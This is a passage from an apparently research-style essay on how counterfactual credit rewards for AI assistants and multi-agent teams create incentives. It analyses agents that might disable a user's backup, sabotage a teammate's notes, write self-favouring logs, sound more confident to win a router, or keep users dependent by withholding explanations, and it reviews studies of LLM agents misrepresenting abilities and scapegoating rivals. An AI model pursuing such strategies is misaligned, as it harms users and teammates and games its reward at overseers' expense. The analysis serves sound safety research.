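| CNESS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Productive | Yes | No | Yes |

Most people would answer yes, no and yes, and only the productive definition gives all three answers. A wrong answer matters to a designer mainly because of the behaviour it would reward.

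Under BV, Suzy's throw is not a cause because her not throwing would also have led to the bottle breaking, by leaving it intact for Billy's rock. An assistant likewise earns nothing when a capable user is on standby, because its failure would have led the user to act. Its expected reward is 0.18, and it gains 0.72 by disabling the user, as under the but-for reward. But BV does count simultaneous causes, so the assistant could gain the same 0.72 by persuading the user to work on the bug whether or not the assistant fails, provided both fixes take effect at the same time. That would waste the user's time but leave the backup intact.

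Rewards based on the modified Halpern-Pearl definition or CNESS avoid this problem, but they reward an agent for operating switches. Suppose a job runs every night on one server and succeeds 80% of the time. The assistant can move it to a second server that succeeds on exactly the same nights, so moving it achieves nothing. But under either definition, the move is a cause of every success, and the assistant expects a reward of 0.8. Even if the second server succeeded on only 70% of nights, the assistant would expect 0.7 for moving the job. If the designer rewards only positive acts, the assistant would get nothing for leaving the job alone.

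Rewarding the assistant for inaction too would remove its reason to move the job, but not its reason to take control of the job. Either position of a switch counts as a cause of the outcome, so once the assistant decides where the job runs, it earns a reward for every success, whichever location it chooses. It therefore gains by getting itself put in charge of processes that already work.

Whether flipping a switch counts as a cause of the train's arrival under the Halpern-Pearl definition also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern finds that the flip is not a cause if one variable records which track the train took, but is a cause if "took the left track" and "took the right track" are separate variables. With separate variables, we can hold "took the left track" at 0 and undo the flip, which leaves the train on neither track, so it does not arrive. Halpern again appeals to normality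 to rule out this scenario. In the nightly job, the assistant would get no reward if the log had one field naming the server, but the full reward if it had a yes-or-no entry for each server.

The productive definition avoids both problems in these examples, but it can still reward unnecessary work. Two fixes that take effect together both count as causes, so an agent can earn a reward by duplicating a fix that was already sufficient. Lee and Bareinboim also consider a bodyguard who adds an antidote when there is no poison. Their definition makes the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, and they attribute the intuition that it isn't one to ideas about what is normal. An assistant rewarded under this definition could earn rewards by guarding against faults that were never going to occur. This would waste effort, though it is probably a smaller problem than sabotage.

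### How finely the overseer models events

The productive definition counts Suzy as a cause only if there is a record of whose rock hit. Lee and Bareinboim show that without such a record, an agent with a backup can be indistinguishable from a switch. Let X = 1 if the agent acts and Y = 1 if the outcome occurs, and suppose that a backup is certain to succeed if the agent does nothing. Then Y = X ∨ ¬X, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", so Y is always 1. A switch has the same equation if we leave out its two routes, so a definition that doesn't count switches as causes can't count the agent as one here.

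An evaluator who assumes the user is ready, and records only whether the assistant acted and whether the script works, would therefore see a switch. The assistant would earn nothing whenever the user could have fixed the bug, and its gain from disabling the user would return to 0.72.

More detail about the mechanism does not always help. In Lee and Bareinboim's model of early preemption, Billy sees Suzy throw her rock and so doesn't throw his. Suzy's throw is still not a cause under their definition, even though the model includes variables for whose rock hits. Her throw determines whether Billy throws, so in effect it selects which child breaks the bottle. A user who waits for the assistant is in the same position as Billy, and in that case the modified Halpern-Pearl definition removed the gain from disabling the backup outright.

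They offer two ways to restore the usual verdict. One is to record who brought about the outcome, so that "Suzy broke the bottle" and "Billy broke the bottle" are different outcomes. Suzy's throw then passes even the but-for test, because without it the outcome would have been "Billy broke the bottle". For the assistant, this amounts to being rewarded for every bug it closes itself.

The other solution borrows the legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, under which a voluntary act by somebody else breaks a causal chain. The evaluator treats Billy's decision not to throw as voluntary and holds it fixed, so without Suzy's throw nobody breaks the bottle. The evaluator must then decide which backups make voluntary choices. Presumably a user who stands back makes one, while a program that starts automatically when the assistant fails does not. The assistant would then expect a reward of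 0.9 alongside the user and only 0.18 alongside an equally reliable program, so it would have a reason to disable the program but not the user.

How the outcome is recorded can also determine whether an agent gains by acting first or last. In another of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, Alice and then Bob send files to a server. Alice is the sole cause of the server's final contents if it keeps only the first file, and Bob is if later files overwrite earlier ones. If the server merges the files, both are causes. All the definitions they compare agree in each case, so the incentive here depends entirely on how the system handles and records the files. On a server that overwrites files, an agent gains by being last. Similarly, an assistant could wait for the user to write a working fix and then replace it with its own shortly before evening.

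An evaluator who asks only whether the agent was a cause can even make it the sole cause in a tie. In the forest fire example, Halpern supposes that we care only whether lightning was a cause, and so add a variable for "match but no lightning". This variable is 0 in the actual case. If we hold it at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning becomes the sole cause and the match isn't even part of one. Halpern regards this as a feature, because the variables reflect what the modeller cares about, but it is less desirable in a reward. If a log had an entry for "the user fixed it without the assistant", but no equivalent entry for the assistant, the assistant would count as the sole cause in every tie. An agent that writes its own logs might learn to write them this way.

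Lee and Bareinboim cite Halpern's result that, without assumptions about normality, Halpern-Pearl verdicts can switch endlessly between "cause" and "not a cause" as a modeller adds variables, even if the additions preserve every relationship already in the model. They prove that verdicts under their own definition cannot switch endlessly in this way, but whether such additions can ever change those verdicts remains an open question.

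Designers also have reason to keep models coarse because detailed ones are slow to evaluate. In Lee and Bareinboim's benchmark on randomly generated models, their programs for the modified Halpern-Pearl, BV and CNESS definitions all exceeded a ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. Their program for the productive definition usually took less than a second with 20 variables, if no variable depended directly on more than three others. A training run may need to calculate millions of rewards, so even a second each could be too slow. A designer who simplifies the model to save time may remove the variables that distinguish preemption from a switch.

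### Sharing the credit

An evaluator could give the agent part of the credit instead of only deciding whether it is a cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines the *degree of responsibility* of a cause as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. Something that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k = 0 and each supporter has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so k = 5 and each supporter has degree 1/6.

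Suppose an agent and three backups all act at once, and any one of them is enough to produce the outcome. The agent's degree of responsibility is 1/4. If it disables the backups one at a time, its degree of responsibility rises to 1/3, then 1/2 and finally 1. Its but-for credit stays at 0 until it disables the last backup, then jumps to 1.

Chockler and Halpern also use the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. They advise engineers who want a robust system to ensure that no component has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. Rewarding an agent for a high degree of responsibility therefore gives it an incentive to make the system fragile.

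The incentive changes more gradually when backups are unreliable. The following table assumes that the agent's attempt works with probability 0.9 and each backup works independently with probability 0.8. The agent's reward is its degree of responsibility, and the evaluator ignores who finished first.

| Backups remaining | Success rate | Expected but-for reward | Expected degree of responsibility |
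|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.036 | 0.372 |
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.180 | 0.540 |
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Disabling all three backups raises the agent's reward by 0.62 under graded credit, compared with 0.89 under the but-for reward. But disabling just one raises it by 0.09, compared with 0.03. This matters for systems that learn by small improvements. Suppose each act of sabotage reduces the agent's other rewards by 0.05. Under the but-for reward, an agent that considers one act at a time would not disable the first backup, although disabling all three would raise its total reward. Under graded credit, each act raises its total reward, and the first lowers the success rate by only about 0.3 percentage points.

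Human judgement may create a similar incentive even if no one writes a formula. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degree of responsibility qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. Raters who reward an assistant according to how much it contributed may well give it more when fewer other people could have done the job.

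As with the yes-or-no definitions, the result depends on the model. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because Billy's throw has to change before hers is decisive. Chockler and Halpern find that her degree rises to 1 once the model includes whose rock hit, because the evaluator can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit without changing anything. They add that an evaluator might reasonably exclude the imagined case in which Billy throws at an intact bottle and misses, which returns her degree to 1/2. In the standard example with a single backup that the agent always beats, the agent would expect a reward of 0.9 if the evaluator allows that case, and disabling the backup would gain it nothing. If the evaluator excludes the case, the agent would expect 0.54, and disabling the backup would gain it 0.36.

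Chockler and Halpern define *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect, given what it believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, while each has degree of blame 1/10. A reward based on the agent's own beliefs would create another odd incentive, to avoid checking whether anybody else was working on the bug, because an agent that never finds out about its backups would expect to be fully responsible. Chockler and Halpern mention that a court may instead consider what the agent should have known, which would remove most of this incentive.

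Another way to share credit is the *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. It is the difference a contributor makes on joining a project, averaged over all the orders in which the contributors could join one at a time. With four sufficient causes, whichever joins first produces the outcome and the others add nothing, so each has a value of 1/4. Removing the backups one by one again raises the agent's share to 1/3, 1/2 and 1.

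Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, apply this rule to groups that could have prevented an outcome. They reject the idea that Suzy alone is responsible for the broken bottle. They argue that if two assassins shoot somebody without knowing about each other, we would hold both responsible, even if one bullet arrives first. They also object that the Halpern-Pearl test relies on a scenario where Billy's rock misses, which nobody could have chosen. Under their approach, only Suzy and Billy together could have kept the bottle whole, so each gets 1/2 of the responsibility.

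This removes the assistant's reason to race, because its share is 1/2 whoever finishes first. But its gain from disabling the user is fixed at pq/2 = 0.36. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, that gain would be the same in an even race but smaller for an agent that usually wins its races.

Splitting credit does not prevent conditional disabling either. Baier and colleagues describe an accident with three victims and four bystanders, each of whom can help one victim. Only one bystander helps, and the other three share responsibility for the deaths equally. If the last bystander would have helped had the third done so, the third bystander's share rises from 1/3 to 2/3, because the third's choice now determines the last's. An agent can use the same effect to gain more credit for good outcomes. If the assistant rigs the user's access so that the user can work only if the assistant makes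 an attempt, the assistant's expected Shapley value rises from 0.54 to 0.94. Its expected degree of responsibility rises further, to 0.98.

The two kinds of graded credit differ more when the parties have to cooperate. Shapley values normally add up to 1, while degrees of responsibility can add up to much more. In the 11–0 election, each voter has a Shapley value of 1/11 but a degree of responsibility of 1/6. Suppose a bug can be fixed only if the user supplies a log file and the assistant reads it correctly. Both are but-for causes with a degree of responsibility of 1, but each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The assistant gains nothing by disabling the user, since the repair would then fail. But it could double its Shapley value by collecting the log file itself, so a Shapley reward gives it a reason to make the user unnecessary.

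## When several AI agents are trained on their own contribution

When several AI agents work on one task, each may be a backup for the others. The simplest way to reward them is to give every agent the team's reward. Suppose three assistants work on the same failing script, and each receives a reward of 1 if the script runs by evening. One fixes the fault, another fixes it again, and the third only tidies the comments, but all three receive 1. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) describes this as the credit assignment problem for teams, in which the same reward follows useful, redundant and ineffective actions. Agents can still learn from a shared reward, because success follows useful actions slightly more often than other actions. But learning can be slow, because much of the variation in an agent's reward comes from what its teammates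 did.

The *difference reward*, a classic alternative that goes back to Wolpert and Tumer in 1999, is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without the agent. It can be negative. If an assistant overwrites a teammate's working fix with a broken one, its difference reward is −1, whereas a but-for reward would be 0. In the standard example, the agent's attempt can only help, so the two rewards are the same and the agent's expected reward is 0.18.

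The wildfire benchmark tests difference rewards on agents that fight a simulated fire. The evaluator replays one step of the simulation without a given agent's suppression and compares the results. The final burn score, which measures how long each part of the map burned, was 26.6% for agents trained on a shared reward and 20.9% for agents trained on difference rewards. The experiment repeated the training with eight random seeds, and with every seed the agents trained on difference rewards did better than those trained on the shared reward. They also did better each time than agents rewarded locally for suppressing areas beside the fire.

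Difference rewards can evidently help a team learn, but they are calculated in much the same way as a but-for reward, under which the agent in the standard example gained 0.72 by disabling its backup. Whether a difference reward creates the same incentive depends on what the agent can do to the baseline.

### Rewarding only the selected agent

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies teams of language models that each write an answer. A program called a router picks one answer, and only that answer earns a reward. Developers can give the reward to every agent or, under a rule known as winner-take-all, only to the agent whose answer the router picked. Winner-take-all resembles a reward for the actual cause in a race, except that the router chooses the winner.

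In the example, the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Agent 1's contribution is how much the team's expected reward would fall if agent 1 left and the router had to use agent 2's answer. The displaced return is how much less agent 2 earns because agent 1 is present.

| Correct answers | Team's expected reward | Winner-take-all pay to agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Return displaced from agent 2 |
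|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1's | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2's | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns add up to agent 1's reward in every row. If both agents are right, the team would do just as well without agent 1, but agent 1's expected reward is still 0.8, all of which agent 2 would otherwise have received.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove a general version of this for policy-gradient training, which adjusts an agent's parameters to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. The gradient is the direction of adjustment that raises expected reward fastest. Under winner-take-all, the agents' expected rewards add up to the team's, so an adjustment that raises agent 1's reward may raise the team's total or only take reward from the other agents. They show that winner-take-all follows the gradient of the agent's own reward, which differs from the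 team's gradient by exactly the effect on how much reward the agent takes from the others.

For example, suppose agent 1 is right 60% of the time and agent 2 is right 80% of the time, and the router still picks agent 1 with probability 0.8 whether or not it is right. Agent 1's expected reward is then 0.48, agent 2's is 0.16, and the team's is 0.64. If agent 1 learns to sound more confident without becoming more accurate, the router might pick it with probability 0.9. Agent 1's expected reward would rise to 0.54, but agent 2's would fall to 0.08 and the team's to 0.62, because the router would pick the more accurate agent less often.

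This bias disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers, because agent 1 then can't affect how often the router picks it. Ben-Gal and Tong warn that when the router rates answers, winner-take-all trains agents to get selected instead of helping the system succeed, and that reward metrics may not reveal the problem. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, prove a related result about credit for intellectual work. Rules that satisfy standard fairness conditions can lead a creator to choose a worse method because she would get more of the credit for it.

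### Subtracting a baseline the agent cannot affect

A difference reward avoids this bias if the expected value of the baseline it subtracts does not depend on the agent's own output. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that subtracting such a baseline leaves the team's gradient unchanged. In symbols, the condition is E[B | H, A] = E[B | H], where H is everything the agent observes before acting, A is its output and B is the baseline.

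The proof relies on the probabilities of the agent's possible outputs adding up to 1. Training makes an output more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it, but it cannot make every output more likely. Subtracting the same amount from the reward for every output therefore has no effect on average. Suppose a careful fix gives the team an expected result of 0.98 and a hasty one gives 0.92. If the team would have managed 0.80 without the agent, the difference rewards are 0.18 and 0.12, so the careful fix is still better by 0.06.

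A difference reward that meets this condition gives an agent the same incentives as the team's outcome reward. Its only advantage in training is that it can be less noisy. An agent trained on the team's outcome has no reason to disable another useful agent, and this difference reward gives it none either. The designer also shouldn't expect the difference reward to instil a different goal, such as looking for work nobody else can do, beyond what the team's reward already encourages.

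Ben-Gal and Tong's *removal* baseline deletes the agent and runs the rest of the team without it. Their *retention* baseline keeps the other agents' outputs but replaces the agent's own output with an average of its usual outputs. Retention works even in a team that can't function without one of its members, but like COCOA it compares the agent only with its own usual behaviour.

### Results on mathematics problems

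Ben-Gal and Tong tested these methods on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems with answers that a program can check. The agents were copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, each with its own role prompt and a small set of trainable weights. Before training, the agents solved 51% to 61% of the problems. At each training step, every agent wrote four answers to a problem. These were grouped into four sets with one answer per agent. The router selected one answer from each set, and the program graded only the selected answers.

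The first test, with three agents, compared the noise in each reward signal with that of a shared reward. The exact removal contribution had 0.37 times the noise, but calculating it requires grades for answers that the router did not pick. An estimate that used only the available grades had 1.90 times the noise early in training and 15.4 times after training. The estimate divides by the probability that the router picks a given answer, which becomes very small once the router is confident. A modified version without this division reduced the noise to 0.73 times that of the shared reward.

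The less noisy signal did not lead to better training. Over seven runs of 500 updates, accuracy on 1,319 test problems rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points with the modified signal, 3.4 with the original estimate and 4.6 with the shared reward. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance, and all four of Ben-Gal and Tong's predictions about training failed.

A shared reward becomes noisier as the team grows, so another experiment used teams of nine. Each team had three untrained agents and two groups of three identical copies. Within each group, one copy learned from the shared reward, another from winner-take-all and the third from an estimate of its removal contribution. The copies worked from the same problems, selected answers and rewards, so differences in the team's luck could not explain differences between them. The table gives the average change in accuracy,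 in percentage points, for 21 teams. The number in brackets is how many copies "collapsed", or ended more than 5 points below the untrained agent. The learning rate determines the size of each update.

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
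| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

The pre-registered test covered the three lowest rates. At those rates, the copy trained on its contribution beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). It beat the winner-take-all copy in 21 of 30, which is weaker evidence of a real difference (p = 0.071).

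This experiment could not show winner-take-all failing, because the router picked answers at random, which removed the bias. In the three-agent tests, where the router did rate answers, the bias was not statistically detectable. Apart from the proof, the best evidence for the bias comes from eight small simulated systems with exact gradients, where winner-take-all ended up performing worse than shared reward every time. In all the GSM8K experiments, the agents wrote their answers in parallel without seeing each other's work, so they could not sabotage each other.

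*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that work in sequence. A "thinker" writes out its reasoning, and a "solver" reads it and gives the final answer. The solver also answers the problem without the thinker's text. The thinker's credit is the score with its text minus the score without it, so it earns nothing if the solver would have been right anyway. Removing the solver would leave no answer, so the solver learns from a weighted mixture of its scores with and without the thinker.

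They trained four models on problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on several sets of math problems. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers with a shared reward, then with counterfactual credit.

| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0, 61.0 | 20.0, 35.0 | 43.9, 41.6 | 13.6, 14.7 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8, 53.4 | 25.0, 35.0 | 38.7, 39.5 | 16.5, 20.2 | – |
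| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4, 77.6 | 57.5, 45.0 | 57.7, 59.7 | 24.6, 26.1 | 13.3, 10.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0, 79.4 | 42.5, 52.5 | 58.7, 57.4 | 26.8, 27.9 | 13.3, 6.7 |

Counterfactual credit did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons, including all four on MATH500, but many of the differences were small. Under another training algorithm, the olmo3 7B model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with counterfactual credit and 87.0% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and counterfactual credit used more computation, so these results are fairly weak evidence that it trains better teams.

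Li and colleagues argue that their method discourages free-riding because a redundant thinker receives no credit. But they also prove that subtracting the solver's solo score doesn't change the thinker's gradient on average. So before any rescaling of the rewards, the method should discourage free-riding no more than a shared reward does, except by making the signal less noisy. Modest and uneven gains are about what one would expect.

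### Where the guarantee stops

Within a single attempt at a problem, the thinker has no reason to sabotage the solver. Suppose the solver succeeds with probability 0.8 alone and 0.9 with a helpful explanation, so the thinker's expected credit is 0.1. If the thinker instead writes something misleading, the solver's chance with that text might fall to 0.5. Its chance alone stays at 0.8, because the solo attempt doesn't include the text, so the thinker's expected credit falls to −0.3.

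*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian et al., 2026) extends this approach to longer sequences of agents. Each agent's baseline depends only on what earlier agents did, and its credit includes the effect of its output on later agents. An agent that misleads a later one therefore lowers its own credit if doing so makes the team less likely to succeed.

Li and colleagues claim that the baseline is independent of the thinker's output only within the current attempt, and Deshmukh and colleagues leave out any state that carries over from one step to the next. An agent that can alter something persistent, such as a shared file or a teammate's memory, may affect later baselines.

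An assistant might first decide whether to delete the user's log file and then submit a change to the script. The evaluator saves a copy of the environment just before the change and replays it without the change. The condition holds for the submission, which can't affect the saved copy, but fails for the decision about the log file, which comes before the copy is saved. If deleting the file prevents the user from fixing the bug, the difference reward rises by 0.72, just as the but-for reward did.

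The wildfire benchmark also starts each replay from the current state of the simulation. If training credits early actions with later rewards, an agent could in principle let a fire spread so that fighting it later makes a bigger difference. The results don't suggest this was a serious problem, since difference rewards reduced the burn score.

Sabotage through memory might be harder to notice. Suppose the solver keeps notes between problems, and the thinker can edit them. The thinker could insert a wrong formula and correct it in every explanation it writes. The solver would still succeed with probability 0.9 when it reads the explanation, but its probability of succeeding without one might fall from 0.8 to 0.3. The thinker's expected credit on later problems would then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 with no change in the team's accuracy. This is a form of conditional disabling, because the solver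 does worse only when the thinker does not help.

Whether training would reinforce the edit depends on which rewards it credits to that action. If training rewards each output only for the score on the current problem, as *MONA* does for individual steps, the edit gets no extra reward for its effect on later problems. Li and colleagues also compare attempts at the same problem, so a change that raises the thinker's credit equally in all of them would cancel out. But sabotage could be favored if it took effect within the same attempt, if training added up rewards over many problems, or if a developer kept whichever agents had the highest average contribution.

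Selection of that last kind can change behaviour without an explicit reward. In one condition of *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), language-model agents came to use less text and became less accurate, even though the experimenters never told them the payment rule or gave them feedback.

In Li and colleagues' method, the solver's training also gives less weight to the solver's solo score the more the thinker has contributed on past problems. If the thinker's average contribution is zero, the solo score gets half the weight. If the team succeeded 77.6% of the time and the solver always failed alone, the paper's formula would reduce that weight to about 13%. A solver that comes to rely on the thinker would therefore get less training in working alone, which could make it rely on the thinker even more.

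There is no sign that this happened in their experiments. In the three models they tested, removing the thinker after training reduced MATH500 accuracy from 61.0% to 56.4%, from 53.4% to 52.0% and from 77.6% to 76.0%. Each solver alone still did better than the untrained pair, which scored 54.0%, 46.2% and 74.4%.

### Sabotage among people who compete for pay

Economists have studied a similar problem among workers whose pay depends on how they compare with their colleagues. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argues that narrowing pay differences among such workers reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm. People usually try to hide sabotage at work, so some of the best evidence on it comes from laboratory experiments.

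Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, put 336 students in groups of four, each with one principal and three agents, that stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, the principal chose the agents' total pay and how much more the winner would get than each of the two losers. Each agent then chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which raised their own output. In most versions, they also chose a sabotage level from 0 to 50, which lowered both rivals' output. Effort and sabotage were both costly to the agent, sabotage more so. Chance raised or lowered each agent's output by up to 60 units, and the agent with the highest output won the larger prize.

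An extra unit of either effort or sabotage improves an agent's position relative to both rivals by one unit. In equilibrium, this raises its chance of winning by 1/120, which is worth Δ/120 if the prize gap is Δ. An agent interested only in money should increase each activity until one more unit would cost more than Δ/120. With the experiment's cost functions, the predicted effort is 7Δ/24 and the predicted sabotage is Δ/12. At the largest gap of 192, the predictions are 56 units of effort and 16 of sabotage, while under equal pay both are zero.

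The students responded in the predicted direction, but less strongly. Each extra unit in the prize gap raised sabotage by 0.041, about half the predicted 0.083, and effort by 0.110 instead of 0.292. Compared with equal pay, the largest gap raised effort by 20.9 units and sabotage by 8.2. Each agent had two rivals, so their extra sabotage reduced its output by about 16 units, more than three-quarters of what its own extra effort added. The remaining increase in output was not statistically significant.

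Factors other than money also affected sabotage. In the version with neutral wording, agents chose an average of 5.7 units of sabotage even under equal pay, when it cost them money and could not win them anything. When the instructions described the game as employment and used the word "sabotage", the overall average fell from 9.5 to 7.1. Letting the group exchange messages reduced the average to 4.4, and principals in that version chose high, equal wages almost half the time. In the revised article, published under the same title, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) again found more effort and more sabotage when the prize gap was larger.

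There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. In one survey, workers reported that their colleagues were less willing to help when promotion incentives were strong. A study of football found that measures of sabotage, such as yellow cards, tended to rise after a rule change widened the gap in rewards between winning and losing. Both studies use indirect measures, but their results are consistent with the experiment.

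Relative rewards and but-for rewards create different incentives for sabotage. Suppose the agent and the backup in the standard example compete for a prize of 1. Whoever succeeds when the other fails wins the prize, and a coin toss settles ties. The agent's expected reward is 0.55 if it leaves the backup alone and 0.95 if it disables it, a gain of 0.40. In general, the gain is q/2, where q is the backup's chance of success. The agent's own ability doesn't affect this gain, so an agent that always fails would gain just as much. Under a but-for reward, the gain from disabling the backup outright is pq, where p is the agent's own chance of success. That is 0.72 here but zero for an agent that always fails.

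The prize also gives each agent a reason to disable the other when they work on unrelated tasks, which a but-for reward does not, because neither agent would be a backup for the other. If an agent needs a colleague's log file to succeed, a but-for reward even gives it a reason to help that colleague. The tournament experiments therefore show that people will sabotage others when they benefit from it, but they don't measure how people respond to but-for credit.

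Equal pay removes the incentive to sabotage others in a tournament, much as a shared reward does in a team of AI agents. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* argues similarly that when team members differ in ability and the owner commits to paying them all the same, none has a reason to sabotage teammates in the hope of a more favourable pay structure.

### Experiments on rival language-model agents

Recent experiments suggest that language models sometimes try to harm their rivals even when they haven't been trained on but-for credit. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) places several models in competitive debates and looks for behaviour such as aggression and scapegoating, which it defines as deliberately rating opponents negatively to preserve oneself. Competitive behaviour was less frequent with a fair judge. A biased judge did not reduce it and made some models considerably more sycophantic. Increasing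 the group from 4 to 10 agents made no significant difference.

The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes work in which agents made false claims about their identity and manipulated a group to eliminate rivals. *neuralFOMO* (2025) uses a simpler test to look for envy-like behaviour in eight models. Each model chooses among four ways to allocate points to itself and another model, then can revise its choice after learning whether it is ahead or behind. The experiment found this behaviour in some situations but not others.

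Competition can also change how agents behave over time. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* reviews a bidding experiment in which agents that rewrote their own instructions began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. It also cites El and Zou's 2025 finding that models fine-tuned for audience approval in a competitive setting behaved more harmfully. These studies involve training or adaptation, but the agents compete for contracts or approval, which a competitor can lose while remaining just as able to do the work.

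Agents that rate each other's contributions could take credit more directly. Li and colleagues also test a method in which the thinker and solver adjust their rewards by scoring themselves and each other. If the final answer is correct, an agent can increase its share of the credit by giving its partner a low score. The effect is limited, because the scores can change an agent's reward by at most 0.2, while a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A larger share also means a larger penalty when the answer is wrong, so an agent gains by claiming credit only if it expects to be right.

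None of these experiments trains agents on but-for credit and measures whether they disable a backup, and no other published experiment appears to do so. An experimenter could conveniently adapt Li and colleagues' thinker and solver by giving them a notes file that persists between problems and rewarding the thinker for its total contribution over several problems. The main measurement would be the solver's accuracy on problems it attempts alone. If counterfactual credit teaches the thinker to sabotage the notes, the solver's accuracy alone should fall under that credit but not under a shared reward, even if the pair's joint accuracy stays the same.

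## When the backup is the user's own ability

In the bug example, the user's chance of fixing the script without help stays the same unless the assistant interferes. But people's skills depend on what they practise, so an assistant can weaken this backup just by doing the work it is asked to do.

Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for its *uplift*, the user's success with the assistant minus the success the user would have had alone. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) uses the word similarly, for a joint system in which every type of user does better than they would alone. An uplift reward is a difference reward with the user as the backup. Like other difference rewards, it has the advantage of giving the assistant nothing for help the user didn't need.

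### A two-session example

The calculations in this example are original. A user works with an assistant in two sessions and succeeds with probability 0.9 in each. Alone, the user would succeed with probability 0.5 in the first session. If the assistant does the work in that session, the user gets out of practice, and their probability of succeeding alone falls to 0.3 by the second. If the assistant teaches the user instead, that probability rises to 0.8.

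| First session | Uplift in session 1 | Unaided success by session 2 | Uplift in session 2 | Total uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant does the work | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Assistant teaches | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.5 |

The assistant receives twice as much reward from the user who learns less, although the expected number of successes is 1.8 in both cases. The user notices the difference only when the assistant is unavailable. Loss of skill therefore resembles conditional disabling, because the backup gets worse but the success rate doesn't fall while the assistant is available.

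The assistant does not sabotage anything in either session. A reviewer who read both would see it solve the problems it was given and see its uplift rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and might conclude that it was improving.

An assistant optimised for one session at a time has no incentive to weaken the user. It earns 0.4 in the first session whether it teaches or does the work, and nothing it does during a session changes the user's ability at the start of that session. Subtracting a baseline leaves incentives unchanged when this condition holds. An assistant optimised across both sessions has a strong incentive to weaken the user. Even if doing the work produced no uplift in the first session, the total would be 0.6, more than the 0.5 from teaching.

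An assistant optimised for one session may still erode the user's skill as a side effect. If teaching lowered assisted success in the first session from 0.9 to 0.85, the assistant would do the work instead, for a reward of 0.40 rather than 0.35. It would also do the work under an outcome reward for that session. Making teaching as rewarding as doing the work would fix this, but it would not be enough for an assistant optimised across sessions, because the user's loss of skill itself increases that assistant's reward.

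This motive may still play a part in development even if the assistant is trained on single sessions. Suppose a developer gives two versions of an assistant to different groups for a month, then scores each version by how much better its group performs with it than without it. The version that does the work scores 0.6 and the one that teaches scores 0.1, so the developer keeps the first. If the developer had instead compared each group's performance with the assistant to that of people who had never used either version, both versions would have scored 0.4.

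The example assumes that the user's skill doesn't affect assisted success. This is reasonable for a routine bug but less so for a research paper, where a skilled user gives better instructions and catches more mistakes. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models how people come to delegate, and includes a weight w for how much the quality of assisted work depends on the user's own skill. In a simplified version for this example, assisted success is 0.9 for a user whose unaided success is 0.5, and each additional percentage point of unaided success adds w points to assisted success. With w = 0.2, the user who learned less succeeds with probability 0.86 in the second session, and the user who learned more with probability 0.96. The uplifts are 0.56 and 0.16, so the assistant still gains 0.40 by letting skill decline. That gain disappears only if w is at least 1, meaning that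 skill helps at least as much with the assistant as without it. An outcome reward favours teaching whenever w is above zero.

### Ways to keep a user dependent

The simplest way for an assistant to weaken the user is to withhold explanations. It could fix a crash without mentioning that the script never checks for empty files, leaving the user no better prepared for the next script with the same fault. Omitting the explanation also shortens the reply, which many users would like.

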